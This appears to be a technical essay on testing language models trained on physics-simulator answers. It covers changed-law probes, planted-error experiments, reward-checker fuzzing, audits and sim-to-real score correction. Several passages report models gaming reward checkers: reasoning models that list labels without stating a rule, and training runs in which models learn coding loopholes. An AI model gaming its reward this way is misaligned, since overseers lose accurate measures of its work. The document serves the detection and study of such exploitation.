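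A model that knows a physical law may still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet around a sun, with the force on the planet given at 10 of the 450 points but labeled only as an "outcome". In one prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) with an outcome of $2.908\times10^{-5}$. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply this outcome by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, to get a constant of 0.0212. The outcome at the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), should then be about $3.23\times10^{-5}$, and the other nine known values can be used to check the law. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

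Some lessons from the orbit network probably carry over to language models. Training doesn't push a model to distinguish cases that earn the same reward, and the Othello networks similarly confused boards with the same legal moves. Training on narrow data can also weaken a network's existing representations, as happened with speed and distance in the orbit network. A language model trained only on questions with ordinary gravity and no air may likewise get worse at questions with other conditions.

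The finding about encoding probably doesn't apply directly to language models, because they have already learned how numbers are ordered. Fine-tuning a language model on forces wouldn't show much either, since the model might retrieve the formula, so a better test is to change the physics in the question.

### Changing the law in the question

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) described invented worlds in everyday language and asked models to work out the rules and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five attempts per world. In one world, speed is proportional to force, so objects stop as soon as nothing pushes them. Another follows Aristotle's physics. In each of these two worlds, 6 of the 15 attempts passed every stage.

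No model passed in Decay World, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The most common error was to assume that energy decayed by 1% a second and work out the other quantities from that. For a weight on a spring that starts with a 10 cm swing, the world's rule gives 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Assuming a 1% loss of energy per second instead gives 6.1 cm, because energy grows with the square of the swing. Models that made this error described the new rule correctly but calculated with ordinary physics. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, but the pattern shows that grading explanations without checking the numbers can miss such errors.

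Several other tests also alter the physics:

- Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, changed exponents and operations in 12 known laws to make 108 new ones, and adjusted the units of a constant so that each equation stayed consistent. The models had to find the law by experiment. GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of the easiest tasks and 40% of the hardest.
- *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has models place test particles in worlds with unusual forces and infer the equations of motion.
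- *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) compares one normal scene with 14 that each change a single law.
- *InfiniteWorld* (2026) pairs questions with simulated videos of normal and altered physics, to catch models that answer from habit without using the video.

Most of these ask a model to discover a law. For a model trained on simulated exam questions, it is simpler to state the change and see whether the answer follows. Suppose gravity weakens as $1/r^n$ instead of $1/r^2$. A planet on a circular orbit then needs $v^2/r \propto 1/r^n$, so the time it takes to go round is

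$$T \propto r^{(n+1)/2}.$$

If the orbit becomes four times larger, the period grows by a factor of $2^{n+1}$. The answer is 8 for real gravity, 5.7 for $n = 1.5$ and 11.3 for $n = 2.5$. A model that recites Kepler's rule will say 8 every time. (Values of $n$ from 3 upwards make circular orbits unstable, so a simulated planet would soon drift off its path.)

Other changes should leave the answer alone, and a good test includes both kinds, for the same reason that the inductive bias probe has two measures:

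| Change stated in the question | Right answer | Answer from a likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity falls as $1/r^{1.5}$, and the orbit is four times larger | Period 5.7 times longer | 8 times longer (usual law) |
| Gravity doubles, for a pendulum | Period 0.71 times as long | Unchanged (change ignored) |
| Gravity doubles, for a weight bouncing on a spring | Unchanged | 0.71 times as long (pendulum rule) |
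| Air is present, and a table-tennis ball falls for one second | 4.14 m | 4.905 m (air ignored) |
| Air is present, and a steel ball of the same size falls for one second | 4.90 m | 4.14 m (same correction for every ball) |

The two rows about air change the physical conditions but not the law, so they test whether the model stops using its usual approximation when it no longer holds. The simulator can supply answers for all five rows if it includes drag and lets the builder change how gravity varies with distance.

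Each response then follows the changed law, gives the answer from the usual physics, or is wrong in some other way. It makes sense to count only the questions whose ordinary version the model gets right, so that weak arithmetic isn't mistaken for a failure to follow the law. The rubric in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) is also useful for grading the reasoning. It gives 3 points for applying the new law throughout, 2 for trying but making a serious error, and 1 for mostly reverting to real physics.

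The test should compare the model's scores on changed-law scenes before and after simulator training. A capable model may already be able to follow a stated law through general reasoning, so a high score after training proves little by itself about what the training taught. A lower score after training would mean that the training had tied the model to the simulator's fixed physics, even if its exam scores rose. The obvious remedy is to add some changed-law scenes to the training set, but the builder should then reserve certain changes, such as altered exponents, for the test.

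## Tests that reveal copied or exploited errors

A language model can follow an invented law of gravity correctly and still assume 10% too much friction. Changed-law tests show which law a model uses but reveal little about the accuracy of its constants, so copied and exploited errors need separate tests. The tests that take the least work come before training, when fixing a fault means regenerating some questions rather than, as can happen after training, repeating the whole run.

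### Before training

Rerunning a sample of scenes with a finer time step exposes large numerical errors, but a bug or a missing force survives any step length. The next test therefore computes the same answers with a second simulator that other people built. Write the two answers as

$$y_A = f + c + a, \qquad y_B = f + c + b,$$

where $f$ is the right answer, $c$ is the error that both simulators share, and $a$ and $b$ are their separate errors. The difference is $a - b$, so the comparison exposes a bug in either program but is blind to $c$. Two engines with the same contact solver share part of their error. So do two good engines that read a friction value from the same faulty input file.

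Comparing the two engines on a few hundred questions is enough, because if a fault affects 1% of the questions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This takes little computing, but someone has to describe each type of scene to the second engine, which may take days. A disagreement doesn't show which engine is wrong. For a simple scene, a textbook solution can settle the answer, and the builder can drop the other disputed questions.

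The reward checker should be tested too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, which means feeding it large numbers of odd answers before a model can find the loopholes. For a physics checker, these could include the right number in other units, an answer with two numbers in it, and a range such as "0 to 100 m". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One checker in the audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Fuzzing takes minutes, but it can't detect a wrong reference answer.

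### Planting a known error

The most direct way to learn how much of a simulator's error a model absorbs is to create an error of known size. Make a copy of the simulator in which friction is always 10% higher than the question states. Train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with answers from the correct simulator and one with answers from the faulty copy. Then ask both models new friction questions and compute the share of the error that the second model copied:

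$$\kappa = \frac{\hat y_{\text{faulty}} - \hat y_{\text{correct}}}{y_{\text{faulty}} - y_{\text{correct}}}.$$

The terms with hats are the models' answers, and the others are the simulators'. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no copying, and 1 means complete copying. For example, a block on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.3 accelerates at 2.36 m/s² in the correct simulator and 2.10 m/s² in the faulty one. If the two models answer 2.36 and 2.18, $\kappa$ is about 0.7.

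Single answers vary, so the test needs many questions. If each model's answers scatter by 5% and the planted error shifts the right answer by 10%, the standard error of $\kappa$ over 200 questions is 0.05. The median is safer than the mean because one botched calculation can produce an absurd value. A third training run, on the correct simulator with a different random seed, shows how much two models differ when neither was trained on the planted error.

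RLVR puts little pressure on a model to copy an error smaller than the reward tolerance. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the planted error changes the block's acceleration by only 2%. It therefore makes sense to report $\kappa$ separately for questions where the error changes the answer by more than the tolerance and questions where it changes the answer by less.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a language model that learns from a simulator's answers, so it is a proposal. Egashira and colleagues came closest, but they planted their errors in the reward checker. Robotics researchers have planted errors in the simulator. *DROPO* (2022) set the torso mass of a simulated hopping robot wrong by 1 kg, trained controllers with it, and tested them in the original simulator. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) did the same in MuJoCo with friction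 and mass errors of several sizes. The DROPO method estimates ranges for a simulator's parameters from recorded motion, and it compensated for the wrong mass by widening the ranges of the other parameters. An unusually wide fitted range can therefore indicate a fault elsewhere in the simulator.

A low $\kappa$ is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may have resisted the error only by relying on what it already knew. *QuantiPhy* (2025) describes a model that answered with ordinary gravity for a simulated basketball scene with altered physics. In another case, a model ignored the measurements in the question and estimated a car's width almost correctly from general knowledge. In *InfiniteWorld*, Qwen3.8-27B kept choosing the answer that fits normal gravity even after the researchers changed its position in the list of options. Physics textbooks cover friction, so a model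 might resist a friction error and still absorb an error about a new alloy. A second planted error should therefore concern something no model has read about, such as the viscosity of an invented liquid.

Planted faults can also measure how well the other tests work, which software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a colleague hides 20 faults in the simulator, and the testers find 15 of them along with six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tests catch 75%, so there were about eight real faults and two remain. Real faults are often subtler, so two is probably too low. Error seeding needs only simulator runs, while each measurement of $\kappa$ needs extra training runs. Using a small model makes those runs practical, though it probably copies more errors than a large one that knows more physics.

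### During training

The training reward can't reveal a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting such answers. In the falling ball example, a record of "4.905 m, reward 1" looks the same whether the question was about an ideal ball, for which the answer is right, or a real one, for which it is wrong. The paper therefore uses audits, in which someone labels whether each answer in a sample is actually correct. In its experiments with contextual bandits, which are simple one-step learning problems, a training correction based on these labels reduced exploitation of checker errors and increased the number of correct answers.

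An audit of a simulator-trained model could take 100 recently rewarded answers every 20 steps and grade them with a much finer simulation or a second engine. A 200-step run would need 1,000 extra simulations. If the share of wrongly rewarded answers rises from 10% to 25%, the increase is nearly three standard errors with 100 answers per audit. The audit has to use the model's current answers, because a checker's weaknesses depend on the answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

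Some checks don't require a reference answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models examples from which to work out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output labelled each train correctly. Reasoning models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often listed each train's label without stating a rule, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not. A real rule still works after everything in the problem is renamed, so renaming exposes answers that only list labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, a gap between the checker's reward and the true reward opened at about step 250 of training. The gap stayed close to zero with a checker that applied the renaming test.

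Many changes to a physics question have known effects on the answer. Mirroring a scene should only mirror the motion, switching from kilograms to grams shouldn't change it, and doubling the mass of a sliding block leaves its acceleration the same. A program can apply these changes to every question, and each question then needs only a few extra answers. These tests miss any error that obeys the same symmetry. With 10% too much friction, for instance, a block's acceleration is wrong but still doesn't depend on its mass.

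Conservation laws provide a similar test if the model has to give more than one quantity. Suppose a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg ball at rest, and the collision loses no energy. The balls leave at 1 m/s and 4 m/s. A model that answers 1.04 and 4.16 is within 5% on both, but those speeds give the balls 8% more energy than they started with. Surplus energy in one answer could be chance, but in hundreds it points to a fault. The test doesn't detect missing forces such as air resistance, because a ball falling without air still conserves energy.

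The distribution of rewarded answers can also reveal a simulator's error. Suppose the simulator's value is 5% too high and answers within 5% of it are rewarded. The right answer is then 4.8% below the simulator's value, just inside the tolerance. If a model's answers scatter by 2% around the truth, about 36% of its rewarded answers fall in the lowest percentage point of the accepted range. With an unbiased simulator, only about 3% would fall in the lowest and highest percentage points combined. As the model learns the simulator's error, its answers move towards the middle of the range and this sign disappears, so the builder has to plot the answers from the first steps of training.

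A sudden rise in reward may mean that the model has found a trick, but rewards are noisy. With 32 questions and eight answers to each, a batch in which 20% are right has a standard error between 2.5 and 7 points, depending on how similar the eight answers are. Averaging over ten steps reduces that to about 2 points or less, so a 10-point rise on one topic then justifies spending an hour reading answers. This check misses errors that the model copies gradually, because they don't cause a sudden rise.

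A low rate of exploitation before training is little assurance that a model won't learn to exploit errors. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the answers used one. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Ordering the questions from easy to hard made exploitation worse. This is evidence against using that order as a safeguard, at least in coding, and a builder who does use it should audit most closely when the hard questions arrive.

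### Correcting simulated scores with measurements

After training, the model needs a score that doesn't depend on the simulator. Laboratory measurements are expensive, so there will be few of them, but a method called prediction-powered inference combines a few with thousands of simulated results. Each simulated trial grades the model against the simulator, and each paired trial grades it against both the simulator and reality. The estimate of the real score is

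$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}_{\text{simulated score}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - s_j)}_{\text{correction}},$$

where $s$ is a simulated result and $r$ a real one.

Suppose 2,000 simulated trials give a success rate of 0.70, and 50 real trials paired with simulated ones show that the simulator is 0.08 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.62. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{50} = 0.042$. Sampling error in the simulated score raises the total only to 0.044. The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of 0.069, and it would take about 124 real trials to match the combined method.

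For pass-or-fail trials, a spread of 0.3 requires the simulator and reality to disagree in only about one pair in ten. If they disagree in one pair in four, the standard error rises to 0.07 and the simulations add no precision. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the simulated results by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen one it is never less precise than the real trials alone. With plenty of simulations, the best weight reduces the variance to $1-r^2$ times that of the real trials alone, where $r$ is the correlation between paired results, and the best weight is zero if the results are uncorrelated.

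*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, whose confidence intervals hold however bad the predictor is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired real and simulated evaluations and up to 700 extra simulated ones. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the interval for the real score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of hardware savings, reaching the same precision without a simulator would have taken over 25% more real-trial effort. With a second robot model and a correlation of 0.59, the saving was a little over 20%. When that model was restricted to easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

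The guarantee depends on choosing the real trials at random from the same population as the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues had 120 physical objects and took their extra simulated objects from a separate library. They removed those with no real counterpart, but the match was still only approximate. This problem is harder for a physics laboratory. If it can measure sliding blocks but not collisions, the corrected score covers only sliding blocks.

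An average also hides rare errors. If the model is wrong about 1% of questions, 50 random measurements have a 60% chance of including none of them. The builder should therefore add some measurements where the simulator's assumptions are weakest and analyse them separately. Two drops of a table-tennis ball can be enough to expose missing air. If the distance grows as $t^p$, then

$$p = \frac{\ln(y_2/y_1)}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}.$$

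The real ball falls 1.168 m in half a second and 4.140 m in one second, so if distance is proportional to $t^p$, $p$ is 1.83. A model that has copied a simulator that leaves out air resistance gives 2.00.

The value of $p$ tests only the form of the law, so the constant in front of it needs a separate check. Wang and colleagues tested programs that generate videos of falling and sliding objects. Over short stretches, a bouncing ball in these videos could appear to accelerate steadily, as it should, but the closest any program came to gravity's 9.81 m/s² was 1.84 m/s². The airless simulator, by contrast, has the right constant but the wrong form.

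Models can also learn patterns specific to the question generator. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained models to spot errors such as missing shadows in computer-generated images. One model scored 64.0% on new scenes made in the same way as the training scenes, 52.4% when the objects, materials and lighting were new, and 40.8% when a different technique produced the same kinds of error. The equivalent for physics questions is a small test set from a second generator with different templates, which takes some programming but no laboratory time.

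### How well simulated and real scores agree

Robotics groups have compared simulated and real scores more than anyone else. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five control systems, all of them trained without real data from his setup, on a cheap robot arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. *SimFoundry* (2026) compared the two for several robot models on tasks such as stacking dishes. *MANIGUARD* (2026) looked at safety as well as success, under 12 matched conditions. *DreamFAR* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used simulators that had learned from data how scenes change. The intervals below come from the standard formula for a correlation and are rough:

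| Study | Points compared | Correlation (95% interval) | Simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 systems | 1.00 (ranks only) | 9 to 31 points too high |
| *SimFoundry*, dishes | 3 models | 0.88 (too few points) | Far too low, such as 34% against 100% |
| *MANIGUARD* | 12 conditions | 0.91 (0.70 to 0.97) | Show which model is safer, but not how unsafe it is |
| *DreamFAR* | 6 model–task pairs | 0.71 (−0.24 to 0.97) | Tend to be too high |
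| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 models | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.00) | Close to the real ones |

If a simulator adds 20 points to every model's real-world score, its scores still correlate perfectly with the real ones. High correlations therefore justify using a simulator to choose between models, but not to estimate how good the chosen one is. Hickok's overestimates are what one would expect from systems tested in the same simulator they learned in.

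*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five VLA models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One simulator ranked the models perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had a rank correlation of zero when they changed the lighting and other aspects of the scene's appearance. Lightly fine-tuning the models in the best simulator raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before any tuning at showing which changes hurt a model most, perhaps because the models had started to memorise the simulated tasks. Training a model heavily in a simulator may therefore make that simulator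 less reliable for testing it.

### Questions from outside the domain

In use, the model will get questions that no test covered. For a domain check, a second model, or a separate call to the same one, can turn each question into a short list of masses, sizes, times and conditions. A program then computes controlling numbers such as $gt/v_t$ and compares them with the range in which someone has checked the simulator. This takes one short model call per question. When the answers come from a learned simulator whose inputs are already numbers, the density cutoff of Schultz and colleagues makes the same check with a single comparison.

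The check should cover the states the system passes through as well as its starting state. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) notes that learned simulators often apply the law from their training to new conditions. The paper's own model, given the rule for how gravity enters the equations, kept its error near $10^{-10}$ when gravity rose from 1.0 to 1.5. It failed on changes for which it had no such rule. Even with the rule, the remaining error depended on the states the system passed through, and training on a wider range of parameter values brought no measurable benefit.

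An imperfect check can still reduce errors considerably. Suppose 80% of questions lie inside the domain, where the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% lie outside, where it is wrong 60% of the time. Overall, 16% of its answers are wrong. If the check stops 70% of the outside questions and mistakenly stops 10% of the inside ones, the model answers 78% of all questions and gets about 9% of those wrong.

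To test the model itself, the builder can ask how far a table-tennis ball falls in 0.3 seconds and in two seconds. Ignoring air resistance gives a good enough answer for the first, but for the second it gives 19.6 m when the real distance is about 12.2 m. A good response to the second question accounts for air, gives 19.6 m and says that it neglects air, or declines to give a number. The test should also include exam questions that say "neglect air resistance", because otherwise a model that hedges every answer would pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues themselves warn that training on simulator-generated data may build in assumptions that fail in the real world, and they recommend monitoring and field-specific checks after release.

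### Shared assumptions

All of the comparisons between simulators have the same blind spot, the shared error $c$ that cancels in the subtraction. A crystal generator whose reward and benchmark use the same energy model has this problem, and so does a cosmology network that researchers test only on simulations. More comparisons bring little relief. If $m$ checks have errors with an average correlation of $r$, they are worth about

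$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, amounted to about two independent votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

Reported measurements can also contain a simulator's false assumption. Suppose a laboratory drops a table-tennis ball 4.14 m and calculates its impact speed as $\sqrt{2gh}$, or 9.0 m/s, instead of measuring it. The ball actually lands at about 7.1 m/s, but the reported speed agrees with a simulator that ignores air resistance because both use the same formula. Varying a simulator's friction shows how the simulated material behaves, and *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the result applies to a real material only after somebody has checked the simulator against measurements.

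The practical remedy is for the builder of each test to list every program, constant, database and formula behind its reference answers, and to make the same list for the training data. The test can't detect an error in anything that appears on both lists. Making the lists takes an afternoon and often shows where a single new measurement would be most useful.

### Faults, tests and disclosure

| Fault | Tests that reveal it | Tests that miss it |
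|---|---|---|
| Time step too long | Finer step; second simulator with a short step | Audits at the same step |
| Bug in one engine | Second simulator; sometimes conservation laws | Finer step |
| Wrong constant, such as friction | Measurements; second simulator with its own inputs | Finer step; conservation laws; mirrored scenes |
| Force missing from every simulator | Measurements | Every comparison between simulators |
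| Loophole in the reward checker | Fuzzing; audits of rewarded answers | Finer step; second simulator |
| Shortcut that earns the reward | Altered scenes; questions from a second generator | Training reward |
| Error in rare scenes only | Measurements aimed at those scenes | Average score from a small random sample |
| Question outside the domain | Domain check in use | Tests on questions like the training ones |
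| Source shared by test and training | List of sources | Any score based on that source |

Readers can apply this table to somebody else's model only if the developers publish enough detail. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for reward checkers, and Esfahani and colleagues list the software settings that a generated data set should record. Adding the simulator itself gives the following list for a report on a simulator-trained model:

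1. The intended use, and whether the answers should match idealised problems or measurements.
2. The simulator's name and version, its time step and solver settings, the random seeds, and any known defects.
3. The source of each physical constant, and the measurements that someone used to calibrate it.
4. The range of conditions in the training questions, and the estimated error for each quantity they ask about.
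5. A label on each field in the data, as *Physical AI* recommends, to show whether it comes from the simulator's internal state, a rendered image or another model's inference.
6. The reward checker's version, tolerance and rule for extracting answers, with its rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers on the model's own output at the start and end of training.
7. The score from a better check next to the training reward, for every run and for both the final and the best version of the model.
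8. The size of any planted error and the share of it that the model copied.
9. The number of real measurements, how the developers chose them, and the simulated score before and after correction, with an interval.
10. The sources that the training data and the tests have in common.
11. How often the model answers, states its assumptions or declines when a question lies outside the domain.
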